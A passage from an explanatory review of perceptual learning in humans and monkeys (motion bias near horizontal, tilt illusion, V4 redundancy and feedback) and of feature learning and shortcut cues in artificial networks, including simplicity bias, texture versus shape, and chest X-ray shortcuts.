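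This simplified version explains why the bias persists, but not why it might grow. In the full model, the likelihood isn't a symmetrical bell curve, because crowding already suppresses it near horizontal. The increase in gain suppresses it further. This leaves the observer with less evidence for shallow angles, so the average of the remaining evidence can move outwards.

Removing parts of the model shows what each one contributes:

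- Without the increase in gain, the model behaved like the untrained group.
- Without the crowding, the bias had the right pattern but was much too small.
- Without the silent choice, the two peaks merged into one.

The full model accounted for 85% of the variance in discrimination accuracy but only 44% of the variance in average estimates. The amount of crowding was also fitted to each person, so the model's match to the size of the bias is not an independent test of the theory. The version without a silent choice predicted held-out data about as well as the full model, so the two peaks are the main evidence for that step. The model does show that the same change in the neurons can produce both finer discrimination and a persistent or growing bias.

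### When training weakens an illusion

Other experiments have found that practice can make perception more accurate as well as more sensitive. Many of them use the tilt illusion, in which a small patch of stripes appears tilted away from the stripes around it.

Zhang and Li (2020), in *Improved fidelity of orientation perception*, trained ten people to compare a patch surrounded by tilted stripes with a patch on its own. Training lasted five days, with 672 trials a day and no feedback. The smallest difference in tilt that people could reliably detect fell from about 4° to 2°, and so did the size of the illusion. Both improvements remained four months later.

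Further experiments separated the finer discrimination from the weaker illusion. When Zhang and Li rotated the surrounding stripes after training, people kept much of their finer discrimination, but the illusion was weaker mainly for the surround they had trained with. Rotating the central patch had the reverse effect. Across 20 people, the size of one improvement was unrelated to the size of the other.

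Practice at judging the size of the central patch also seems to have weakened the illusion without improving discrimination of tilt. This result is less secure because the group had only six people and Zhang and Li didn't measure their illusion beforehand. Five others, who practised judging the brightness of a dot inside the patch and ignored the stripes, still had an illusion of about 4° afterwards. People apparently have to attend to the patch itself to become less susceptible to its surround. Zhang and Li suggest that people learn to suppress the surrounding stripes, or that the connections through which those stripes affect the patch become weaker.

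Jeong, Han and Choi (2024), in *Specificity of tilt illusion reduction through perceptual learning*, gave people feedback while they rotated the central patch until it looked vertical or horizontal. After five days the illusion had weakened. In a second experiment, it weakened only for the surround used in training. A learned rule could also explain this specificity. The two surrounds were mirror images that made the patch appear tilted in opposite directions, so a rule such as "turn it a little further clockwise" would help with one and hurt with the other. The result is therefore not convincing evidence for Jeong and colleagues' conclusion that perception had changed and that people hadn't simply found a rule for getting the right answer. Zhang and Li's result is better evidence for a change in perception because their participants had no feedback from which to learn such a rule.

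In Wilks, Rees and Schwarzkopf's *Dissociable Processes for Orientation Discrimination Learning and Contextual Illusion Magnitude* (2014), training made people better at discriminating the trained tilt but did not measurably change their tilt illusion. Over three days, 17 people in two experiments practised with isolated patches and received feedback. Earlier work by the same group had found that people who discriminate tilt better tend to have weaker illusions. If the two were inherently linked, the improvement from training should have reduced the illusion by 5° to 8°.

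That result counts against a strong link but does not rule out a moderate one. With 17 people, Wilks and colleagues could reliably detect a change of 4.3° or more in an illusion that averaged 6.2°. They could easily have missed a reduction by half, the size of reduction that Zhang and Li found.

*Motion direction discrimination training reduces perceived motion repulsion* (Jia and Li, 2016) is the closest comparison with the work on near-horizontal motion, and it also used moving dots. When two sets of dots move through each other in different directions, people exaggerate the angle between the directions. In this study, the sets moved 30° to either side of vertical. For six days, 16 people practised telling apart directions close to one of these, shown alone, with feedback. Afterwards they exaggerated the angle less. Practice at judging brightness or speed did not reduce the exaggeration,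 and neither did practice with a direction far from both of the original ones.

### What the disagreement turns on

| Study | Source of the bias | Present during training? | Feedback | Days | Bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szpiro and colleagues | Nearness to horizontal | Yes | No | 3 | Same or larger |
| Szpiro, Spering and Carrasco | Nearness to horizontal | Yes | No | 3 | Larger |
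| Zhang and Li | Surrounding stripes | Yes | No | 5 | About half |
| Jeong and colleagues | Surrounding stripes | Yes | Yes | 5 | Smaller |
| Wilks and colleagues | Surrounding stripes | No | Yes | 3 | No measurable change |
| Jia and Li | Second set of dots | No | Yes | 6 | Smaller |

Feedback doesn't explain the pattern, since Zhang and Li's participants improved without it, and Wilks and colleagues gave feedback with no measurable effect on the illusion. The length of training fits better, because every study that weakened an illusion lasted five or six days and the others lasted three. But Wilks and colleagues gave people 4,800 practice trials in one experiment, more than the 3,360 in Zhang and Li's main experiment. And the bias in Szpiro, Spering and Carrasco's study grew gradually from day to day, so longer training would have had to reverse that trend to reduce the bias.

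The source of the bias is a more likely explanation. A surround is a separate object on the screen, and people can learn to suppress its influence. No such object causes the bias near horizontal. If Szpiro and colleagues are right, that bias comes from the layout of the neurons, a readout that doesn't allow for it, and having to choose between "up" and "down". Practice gives people no reason to correct any of these, because someone who sees 4° as 12° still presses the correct key. Even feedback would only confirm that the answer was right.

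The studies also measure different errors. Jia and Li asked people to compare the directions of one of the overlapping sets of dots and a single moving set. They did this so that any bias relative to the horizontal and vertical axes would affect both and cancel out. Their method therefore can't detect the bias that Szpiro and colleagues measured. A person could become better at judging the angle between two sets of dots and still see each set as moving too far from horizontal.

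An illusion can also look weaker than it is when the standard it is compared with is distorted. Jia and Li favour the explanation that training reduces the response of neurons tuned to the practised direction. These neurons would then have less influence on how people perceive the other set of dots, making that perception more accurate. But single directions close to the practised one would also look further from it than they are, and people used those single directions as the standard of comparison. For the practised direction, part of the measured improvement may therefore come from this new distortion.

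One test would be to train people on near-horizontal motion and show them the true angle after each estimate. Most earlier studies that gave feedback on estimates found that the answers became less scattered, but according to Szpiro and colleagues they didn't examine whether the answers also shifted towards the true values. If answers did shift in the new test, researchers would still have to find out whether people saw the motion differently or had learned to subtract a few degrees. Recording eye movements after training, without feedback, could help them tell which had happened.

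## Whether training changes the detectors or how they are read

As with motion, it is unclear in most perceptual learning whether training changes what people see or only teaches them to adjust their answers. When someone gets better at judging the tilt of a line, the cells that respond to tilt may have changed, or a later stage may be making better use of their unchanged responses. The later stage may also send signals back that alter the cells' activity for as long as the task lasts.

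### What each possibility predicts

If training permanently changes the tilt-sensitive cell's response curve, the cell responds differently whenever a line appears, whatever the person is doing. Improvement should then extend only to the tilts and places that the changed cells cover. The change, including any loss of precision at other tilts, also affects every other task that uses the cell.

If training changes only the readout, other tasks can still use the same cell activity, so they should suffer no distortion. Whether the improvement transfers to new stimuli depends on what the readout has learned. For example, it will transfer to new places if the readout compares tilts anywhere in view, but not if it relies on only a few cells. An improvement that fails to transfer therefore doesn't prove that the detectors changed, although many researchers have interpreted it that way.

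If feedback is responsible, the cell's responses change during the task and return to normal afterwards. The start of each response should stay the same, because signals need time to reach the later stage and come back. Improvement should extend to any stimuli that trigger the feedback. Performance on other tasks should decline little, but during the trained task the cell's activity mixes input from the eye with the brain's expectations.

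### Tilt and motion in the monkey brain

In monkeys, as in people, visual signals pass from V1, the primary visual cortex, through V2 to V4, an intermediate area whose cells respond to tilt and shape. Schoups and colleagues reported in 2001 that training on tilt had changed V1 cells that preferred tilts 12–20° away from the trained one. Their response curves had become steeper at the trained tilt. This fits the formula for Fisher information, which gives these cells a higher value at the trained tilt than cells whose responses peak there.

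A year later, Ghose and colleagues found hardly any change in V1 or V2 after similar training. Results from V4 were more consistent. In 2004, Yang and Maunsell found that after training, V4 cells responded more strongly and to a narrower range of tilts. In 2006, Raiguel and colleagues found that V4 cells had steeper tuning curves and less variable responses after training.

Wenliang and Seitz (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Modeling Visual Perceptual Learning*, point out that the monkeys in these studies had reached different levels of skill. The thresholds below are the smallest differences in tilt that the monkeys could reliably judge by the end of training.

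| Study | Area | Final threshold | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoups and colleagues | V1 | 0.5–1.2° | Steeper slopes in cells preferring tilts 12–20° away |
| Ghose and colleagues | V1, V2 | 3.3–7.3° | Almost none |
| Yang and Maunsell | V4 | 1.9–5.4° | Stronger responses, narrower tuning |
| Raiguel and colleagues | V4 | 1.9–3.0° | Steeper slopes in cells preferring tilts 22–67° away |

V1 changed clearly only in the monkeys that learned to judge differences of about one degree. *Rapid learning in visual cortical networks* describes the changes that experiments had found in single cells as relatively modest, and suggests that learning may have a larger effect on how groups of cells encode information together.

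The classic evidence for a change in readout comes from a study of motion perception. Law and Gold (2008) trained monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots and answer with an eye movement. As the monkeys improved, responses stayed stable in MT, an area specialized for motion, but changed in the lateral intraparietal area, where activity reflects the decision about where to look. The monkeys' choices also became more closely correlated with activity in MT, as expected if training gave more weight to the cells most useful for the task.

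Other recordings are hard to explain by readout alone. In trained monkeys, the posterior inferior temporal cortex, a later stage than V4, had more cells that preferred the trained orientations than cells that preferred the untrained ones. *Perceptual learning of simple stimuli modifies stimulus representations* reports that the effects of training remained while the animals did a difficult task in which the striped patterns were irrelevant. This suggests a lasting change in the detectors, or feedback that has become automatic. *Neuronal basis of perceptual learning in striate cortex* reports that training shifted V1 cells in cats towards finer stripes, but notes that most studies of primates have found little or no change in V1.

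### Steeper slopes or less noise

Lower noise can make a detector more informative, just as a steeper slope can. Halving the tilt-sensitive cell's noise from 4 spikes to 2 raises its Fisher information from 0.25 to 1 and improves its best precision from 2 degrees to 1. Lower noise doesn't use up the cell's limited range, as a steeper slope at the midpoint does, so the cell need not lose precision at other tilts.

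Sanayei, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual learning of fine contrast discrimination changes neuronal tuning and population coding*, found a change in slope. As monkeys learned to sort patterns by contrast, the steepest point of V4 response curves moved towards the boundary between the categories. Cheng, Sanayei and colleagues (2025), in *A neural geometry approach comprehensively explains apparently conflicting models*, put more weight on noise. They measured how much of the gain in information came from each of four changes:

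- a larger distance between the average responses to two stimuli
- less variability from trial to trial
- a different direction of the line joining the two averages
- a different pattern of variability across cells

They applied the method to artificial networks, to brain scans of 22 people who had practised judging motion for ten days, and to V4 recordings from two monkeys learning a contrast task. In all three, the gain came mainly from lower variability, and the distance between averages did not increase significantly. The monkey data leave some doubt about the distance, because they were about 2.4 times as likely if it had changed as if it hadn't. The results also don't show why variability fell, since either better detectors or steadier feedback could have lowered it.

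### Shared information in V4

Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, tested two theories that make opposite predictions. In the classic theory, learning makes the neural code more efficient, so cells duplicate less of each other's information. In the other, generative inference, the brain interprets sensory input using a model of what usually causes it. A sensory cell's activity then represents a posterior belief, which combines the incoming evidence with a prior expectation fed back from later areas. Because many cells receive the same expectation, learning the task should increase duplication.

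Liu and colleagues measured this duplication, or redundancy, as

$$I_{\text{redundancy}} = I_{\text{shuffle}} - I_{\text{real}}$$

$I_{\text{real}}$ is the Fisher information in the recorded activity of a group of cells. To calculate $I_{\text{shuffle}}$, the researchers shuffled the trials separately for each cell. This kept each cell's own responses but removed the fluctuations it shared with other cells, so $I_{\text{shuffle}}$ is the sum of the information in the individual cells.

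For $N$ cells with the same slope and noise, each carrying information $J$, and with a correlation of $\rho$ between the noise of any two,

$$I_{\text{real}} = \frac{NJ}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Two tilt-sensitive cells that each carry information $J = 0.25$ carry 0.5 together if their noise is independent. If their noise has a correlation of 0.5, they carry only 0.33, so a third of the sum is redundant. In a larger group, even a weak correlation can make much of the information redundant. Among 17 cells, a correlation of 0.0625 makes half of it redundant.

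But the average correlation is a poor guide to redundancy. If two cells have opposite slopes, a change in tilt makes one fire more and the other less. Noise that raises both responses doesn't look like a change in tilt, and a readout can cancel it by subtracting one response from the other.

In the experiment, two macaques each learned to judge whether a flickering noise pattern contained more energy at 0° or 90° in one task, and at 45° or 135° in another. Each pattern lasted 1.6 seconds, and the monkeys answered with an eye movement. Arrays of 96 electrodes in V4 picked up about 34 units (single cells or small clusters) per session in one monkey and 83 in the other.

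Redundancy started close to zero and rose with training in all four combinations of monkey and task, until on average about half of each neuron's information was redundant. Redundancy also tended to be higher in sessions where the monkeys were more skilled, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.74.

The rise didn't reduce information. The summed information of the individual cells rose with learning in all four cases, and the actual information of the recorded group rose in three. In the fourth, the monkey seemed to be checking for one of the two diagonals instead of comparing them.

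Feedback can spread existing information about the stimulus to more cells, but it can't create new information. Suppose the information in each of the two tilt-sensitive cells rises from 0.25 to 0.45, and their noise, which was independent before, now has a correlation of 0.5. The two values add up to 0.9, but because the noise is correlated, the pair carries only 0.6. That is still more than the 0.5 it carried before, and the extra came from cells outside the pair. In a simulation with 256 neurons, Liu and colleagues found that the information in small groups rose while the information in the whole population fell slightly. A later area that reads only some of the cells therefore gets more information.

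Redundancy also grew within single trials. In these stimuli, the orientation in the first frames predicts the orientation in later ones, so an expectation can build up. In three of the four cases, redundancy increased across the 1.6 seconds. In the fourth, it was already high in the first 200 milliseconds, and a finer analysis showed that it increased during the first 450 milliseconds.

At the end of nearly every session, the monkeys watched similar patterns without having to judge them. Redundancy during this passive viewing did not rise consistently with skill. Late in training, redundancy was significantly higher during the task than during passive viewing in three of the four cases. The recordings came from the same cells on the same day, so a permanent change in the signals reaching V4 from earlier areas is unlikely to explain the difference.

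This is good evidence that V4 activity depends on the task being performed, but weaker evidence for feedback specifically, because connections within V4 could also spread information between cells. The passive stimuli were fewer and shorter, at 0.4 seconds. Each monkey had learned one of its two tasks before the array was in place, so the recordings missed the earliest learning.

If Liu and colleagues are right, a readout can't safely treat the activity of ten sensory cells as ten independent pieces of evidence. The cells' activity partly reflects the same expectation from the brain, and counting that expectation ten times would make the answer too confident. Expectation can also outweigh the image in vision-language models, although they work differently from the brain.

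### Early and late responses

The timing of V4 activity is another way to test this. In *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two monkeys to find a row of aligned bars hidden among randomly oriented ones. For 15 days the row always had the same orientation, and the monkeys steadily improved. When the researchers rotated the row by 90°, accuracy fell to near its starting level.

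V4 activity in the first 95 milliseconds after the pattern appeared did not change as the monkeys learned. Between 95 and 500 milliseconds, the difference between responses to patterns with and without a row grew with learning. This increase mostly disappeared when the row was rotated.

If the detectors had changed, the gain should have been largest in cells that preferred the trained orientation. One monkey had enough selective recording sites to test this. Discriminability rose by 60% in sites that preferred orientations near that of the row and by 55% in the rest, but the difference wasn't significant. In the other monkey, even sites with little or no preference for orientation got better at distinguishing the two kinds of pattern.

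Guo and colleagues conclude that learning strengthens a representation of the trained row in a later area, which then sends feedback broadly across V4. This broad feedback can still produce an improvement specific to the trained orientation, because a row at another orientation doesn't activate that representation.

Late activity also includes slower signals from earlier areas and exchanges within V4, so it isn't necessarily feedback. The early responses barely distinguished the two kinds of pattern at any point, so a small improvement would have been hard to detect. Faster or stronger attention to the row may also explain part of the gain. Guo and colleagues restrict their conclusion to tasks that require combining information across an image. They accept that the detectors may change for simple judgements of tilt, and they cite evidence that some effects of learning persist under anaesthesia.

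### Where a network changes

In an artificial network, researchers can inspect every weight before and after training. Wenliang and Seitz took the first five layers of AlexNet, an image classifier already trained to recognize objects, and added a readout. They trained the network to classify the second of two striped patches as rotated clockwise or anticlockwise from the first. The rotation ranged from 0.5° to 10°.

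Training on finer tasks changed the network more, and the amount of change grew proportionally more in most of the lower layers than in the higher ones. A likely reason is that the network can soon solve a coarse task by learning a new readout of its existing features. On a fine task, errors remain after the readout has changed, so the gradient keeps changing the layers below it.

This difference was enough to reproduce the main disagreement about V1. Layer 2 units that preferred tilts about 20° from the trained tilt had steeper slopes at the trained tilt after training on differences of 1°, but not after training on differences of 5°. Slopes in layer 5 became steeper in both cases, much like the changes found in both studies of V4. However, the network did not reproduce the drop that Ghose and colleagues had found in the number of V1 cells preferring the trained tilt.

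The type of stimulus also affected where the change occurred. When the network had to judge which of two faces looked more masculine, a larger share of the change was in layers 4 and 5. Wenliang and Seitz also held the lower layers fixed. Learning about tilt suffered once the first two layers were fixed, but learning about faces did not suffer significantly until the first four were.

The amount of change in a layer did not show how much its detectors had improved. Layer 1's weights changed considerably during fine training without any visible rise in its Fisher information about tilt. The largest gains in information were in the highest layers, which benefited from all the changes below them. This network can't show what feedback would add, because its signals travel only forwards.

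Shen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Profiles of visual perceptual learning in feature space*, trained 15 people to judge the tilt of stripes and another 15 to judge which way a face was turned. After 12 daily sessions, both groups had improved most on the stimulus they trained on, but also on every other stimulus tested, up to 90° away. The improvement for faces declined steadily with distance from the trained view, while the improvement for tilt fell off near the trained orientation and then partly recovered further away. Both patterns were still present a month later.

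Shen and colleagues reproduced the two patterns in networks, but the network for faces had 12 layers and the one for tilt had seven, so the simulations can't separate the effect of the stimulus from the effect of depth. The human results do show that an improvement can be partly specific without making untrained stimuli harder to discriminate.

### Fast learning that transfers and slow learning that doesn't

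The amount and variety of practice also affect transfer. In one experiment, people practised the same tilt in the same place for 2, 4, 8 or 12 sessions, and those who practised longer transferred less of their improvement to new conditions. In another, people practised 47 combinations of place and tilt, and their improvement carried over to one they had never practised.

*To Learn or Not to Learn, That is the Question* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) accounts for both results with a model that learns in two ways at once. A fast process learns the task from errors, using whatever features are available. A slow process changes the features to match the most frequent stimuli, without using the correct answers. The simulated task was to judge which of two short lines, one above the other, was further to the left.

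With only the fast process active, accuracy rose at every location, because the model's readout uses the strongest signal from anywhere in the image. When the researchers then stopped the fast process and turned on the slow one, accuracy remained high at the trained location but fell almost to chance (50%) at the others. With both processes active, the improvement transferred to other locations at first and then became increasingly specific to the trained one.

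In this model, the detectors' adaptation slightly sped up learning at the trained location but erased most of the gains elsewhere. With both processes active, the model needed an average of 81.3 passes through training to reach 90% accuracy at the trained location, compared with 84.7 for the fast process alone. Because transfer was built into one process and specificity into the other, the model shows that this combination could explain the human results, but not that the brain works this way. It does suggest a practical remedy, which is to vary the training stimuli before the features adapt to a single condition.

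### Lazy and rich learning

Theorists who study artificial networks draw a similar distinction. In the lazy regime, a network learns its task while its features stay nearly fixed, whereas in the rich regime the features change to suit the task. Lazy learning resembles a change in readout, although all the weights may change slightly.

Changing a single multiplier can shift a network from one regime to the other. Suppose a detector receives an input of 1 through a weight $w$, and the readout weights the detector by $v$. Both weights start at 0.5. The output is $a(vw - 0.25)$, where $a$ is the multiplier, so it is zero before training. The target output is 0.25.

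- With $a = 1$, the product $vw$ has to rise from 0.25 to 0.5. If both weights grow equally, each reaches 0.707, so the detector's response grows by 41%.
- With $a = 100$, the product only has to reach 0.2525. Each weight rises to about 0.5025, and the detector's response grows by 0.5%.

Both networks give the right answer, but only the first has noticeably changed its detector. Chizat and colleagues showed in 2019 that full-sized networks can also perform well when training barely changes their weights.

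Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, argue that two categories are too few. They study the cloud of activity patterns that all the inputs of one class produce, and measure how easily a readout can separate the clouds of different classes. This measure, called manifold capacity, is approximately

$$C \approx \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D}$$

where $R$ is the radius of a typical cloud relative to its distance from the origin, and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions in which it varies. A network with $R = 1$ and $D = 10$ has a capacity of 0.2. It can raise this to 0.5 by halving the radius, or by keeping the radius and cutting the dimensions to 4.

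Trained networks differ in how they increase their capacity. In small networks, moderately rich learning reduced both the radius and the number of dimensions. Richer learning reduced the dimensions further, but the radius grew. Chou and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, from different starting connections. The networks ended with about the same capacity, but some changed less because they started with more useful features. A small change during training is therefore not a sign of poor features.

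Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers on ten classes, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to sort images from 100 other classes. As learning became richer, the probe's accuracy rose and then dropped sharply. Accuracy on the original ten classes kept improving, even for corrupted images, so tests of the original task would not have revealed the damage. Fine-tuning a network on a new task can harm good features in a similar way.

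## Which features a task strengthens when several would do

Even when training changes a network's features, the task may not determine which ones get stronger. In the earlier X-ray example, the learning rule treated a bright spot the same way whether it was diseased tissue or a metal clip. If the clip appears in every diseased training image and no healthy one, a network that detects only the clip classifies every training image correctly. The clip is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not in general.

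Suppose every diseased X-ray contains a clip of strength 1 and a faint shadow of strength 0.2, while healthy X-rays contain neither. With a weight of $w_1$ on the clip and $w_2$ on the shadow, the output for a diseased image is $w_1 + 0.2w_2$, which should equal 1. Weights of 1 and 0 achieve this, as do 0 and 5 and countless mixtures of the two. If both weights start at zero, each training step changes them in proportion to their inputs, and they end at about 0.96 and 0.19. A healthy patient with a clip from an old operation then scores 0.96, while a patient with the disease but no clip scores 0.04.

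Which features a deep network relies on depends on their complexity as well as their strength. A simple cue can reduce the error almost immediately, while a feature that several layers have to assemble is of little use to the readout at first. Once the error is small, training does little to build the more complex feature. This tendency to rely on simple features is called simplicity bias.

When either of two features would be enough for a task, a network may learn to use only one. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on collages that combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. Either part alone was enough to predict the correct label out of ten. When they tested a standard network on collages in which only the photograph predicted the label, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected by chance.

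Adding neurons doesn't necessarily make a network learn more features. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves that when a two-layer network starts with very small weights, the neurons that dominate its early behaviour cluster around a few directions. These directions depend on the data but not on the number of neurons in the layer.

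### When a feature is worth its cost

More data can move a network from a shortcut to the true feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when this should happen by treating learning as compression. Imagine sending the labels of $N$ images to someone who already has the images. You could first send a model that predicts the labels, then the extra information needed to recover the labels exactly. The expected total length of the message is

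$$\text{total bits} = L + N \cdot H$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $H$ is the average number of bits needed per label once the model has made its prediction. A label to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a label it was certain of costs nothing.

The theory predicts that a network will use whichever feature gives the shortest message. It should switch from feature 1 to a more complex feature 2 when the saving on the labels exceeds the extra cost of the description:

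$$N(H_1 - H_2) > L_2 - L_1$$

Suppose a network is learning to recognize a collapsed lung on X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Suppose also that a detector for the drain takes 50 bits to describe and is right 80% of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty per label. A detector for the edge of the collapsed lung takes 500 bits and is right 95% of the time, which leaves 0.29 bits. The lung-edge detector takes 450 more bits to describe but saves about 0.44 bits per image, so the network should switch to it at about 1,030 images.

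Suppose the network could also memorize the faint marks that dozens of scanners leave on their images. Some of these scanners serve wards where nearly every patient has a collapsed lung. Memorizing the marks takes 3,000 bits, but predictions based on them are right 99% of the time, so encoding each label takes another 0.08 bits.

| Training images | Drain | Lung edge | Scanner marks |
|---|---|---|---|
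| 500 | **411** | 643 | 3,040 |
| 5,000 | 3,660 | **1,932** | 3,404 |
| 20,000 | 14,489 | 6,228 | **4,616** |

The shortest message in each row is in bold. Above about 12,160 images, memorizing the marks becomes worthwhile. Training on more images of the same kind then improves accuracy on X-rays from the same hospital but makes the network fail at any hospital with different scanners.

Marty and colleagues tested both switches by training networks to classify coloured handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. In the first experiment, shape always indicated the correct answer, while colour did 75% of the time. Networks trained on few examples relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape.

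In the second experiment, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right only 85% of the time. The meaning of colour was reversed in half of the images, and a column of pixels at the edge showed which meaning applied. Colour and the column together predicted the label perfectly, but using the column required memorizing 100 patterns. The networks relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data, and with more data they relied on the memorized patterns instead.

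To predict the switching points, the researchers measured the description length of each feature separately. They trained networks on data in which only that feature was informative, and added up the excess error the networks made before they had learned it. A feature is therefore "simple" if networks learn it from few examples. The theory avoids circularity by using measurements of each feature alone to predict when networks will switch between features presented together. Across all the settings tested, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

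These experiments used small networks and features that the researchers could control separately. Real images rarely contain cues that are so easy to separate. Measuring a description length also requires retraining a network on many amounts of data. The networks switched between features gradually around the predicted point, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

### Simple features take up more of the activity

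A network can learn a complex feature perfectly even though most of its activity represents a simple one. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. Each property had its own output, so both mattered equally to the task, and the networks got both right on new lists.

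Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in a follow-up, *Representation biases*, that the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard feature about 5%.

A readout can use both features even when one produces much more variance in the activity than the other. Suppose the easy feature moves the activity 3 units either way along one direction and the hard feature moves it 1 unit either way along another, so their variances are 9 and 1. If the noise is 0.1 units, the readout can recover both almost without error. It only has to give the hard feature three times the weight for both to affect the answer equally.

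The gap between the easy and hard features comes partly from the order of learning. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads the related activity over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted all activity related to its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

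Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks learned both kinds perfectly.

The bias towards simple features is common but not universal. In one test, image networks without shortcut connections between layers most strongly represented colour, the easiest feature to learn. ResNets, which have such connections, represented shape most strongly even though they learned it most slowly. With different images and fewer possible answers, the ResNets' bias towards shape reversed.

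Variance is therefore a poor guide to importance, yet many methods for interpreting networks depend on it. Principal component analysis, for example, summarizes activity by the directions in which it varies most. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions, a network still classified the easy feature perfectly but could only guess the hard one. A sparse autoencoder has a similar weakness because its training penalizes squared errors in reconstructing the activity. In the example above, leaving out the easy feature would add 9 to the error, while leaving out the hard one would add only 1.

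Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Two networks that compute the same hard features can look less similar to each other than to a network that computes only easy ones.

A better test of a feature's importance is to change the network's activity and see whether its answers change. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted a network's activity along the direction for the hard feature, its answers about that feature flipped, while its answers about the easy one stayed the same. Flipping the answers took a smaller shift for the hard feature than for the easy one.

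The imbalance can also create a shortcut in a later task. The researchers trained new classifiers on the networks' existing activity to output a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy feature.

### Changing which cue a network learns

The simplicity bias depends partly on a network's activation function, which converts the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs into its activity. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Teney and colleagues replaced ReLU with a curve defined by about 50 adjustable points. They repeatedly trained networks from scratch and adjusted the curve to make them more accurate on separate validation images.

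For the collages, they produced one curve using validation images in which only the digit predicted the label, and another using images in which only the photograph did. They then trained networks with each curve on the original collages, where both parts predicted the label. The first curve made networks rely more on the digit and the second made them rely more on the photograph, so reliance on the simpler cue isn't inevitable.

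The second curve didn't solve the problem, however. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs without a competing digit, and networks trained for long enough ended up relying mainly on the digit. This fits Tsoy and Konstantinov's suggestion that features from the middle of training may transfer better than those from the end. Their own experiments with paired images also support it. Producing the curve also required images that separated the two cues, and the training set had none.

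A weaker simplicity bias isn't always desirable, either. For ordinary image classification, Teney and colleagues' best activation functions closely resembled those already in wide use and improved accuracy very little. The gains were larger for tables of data and for predicting numerical values, where a small change in the input can require a large change in the answer.

### Texture or shape

For years, texture was the standard example of a cue that image networks relied on too much. In 2018–2019, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly named the shape, while convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors across the whole picture, mostly named the texture. Many researchers concluded that these networks were inherently biased towards texture.

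Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify three problems with this test. The "texture" often included recognizable outlines and parts of the second object. It also covered the background, so it took up more of the image than the shape did. People answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

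A choice between conflicting cues also doesn't show how much a network needs either one in a normal image. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs of 16 kinds of object, and 20 people saw each photograph for a fifth of a second. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outlines of parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserved most edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

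The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

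Disrupting local shape lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than reducing texture did. Modern training removed much of this weakness without changing the architecture, so the weakness isn't a fixed property of convolutional networks.

The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable because the alterations were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture in a sample of images, while 6 × 6 shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Comparing people and networks on the same altered images avoids this problem. When texture was reduced, the basic network lost 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%. The network therefore depended more on texture than people did, but it also depended much more on local shape.

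The training images also affect which features a network relies on. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ordinary photographs, medical images and satellite images. Disrupting shape did the most damage with ordinary photographs. Removing colour badly hurt most of the medical networks, but not the one trained on X-rays, which were already greyscale. The satellite networks were the most sensitive to reduced texture, which makes sense because texture helps to distinguish fields from residential areas. Relying on texture is a mistake only if texture no longer predicts the right answer when the network is in use.

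### Chest X-rays without lungs

Medical images contain many cues that predict the diagnosis in some patients but not others. In an earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a network for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.94 on X-rays with chest drains but only 0.77 on those without. The AUC is the probability that the network scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Drains are a treatment for collapsed lungs, so a network that relies on them is least useful for patients who have not yet been treated.

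In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues looked for shortcuts without deciding in advance what they might be. Using 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, they trained networks to recognize five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They trained some networks on whole images, some on only the lungs, and others on images with the lungs blacked out, either along their outline or with a rectangle.

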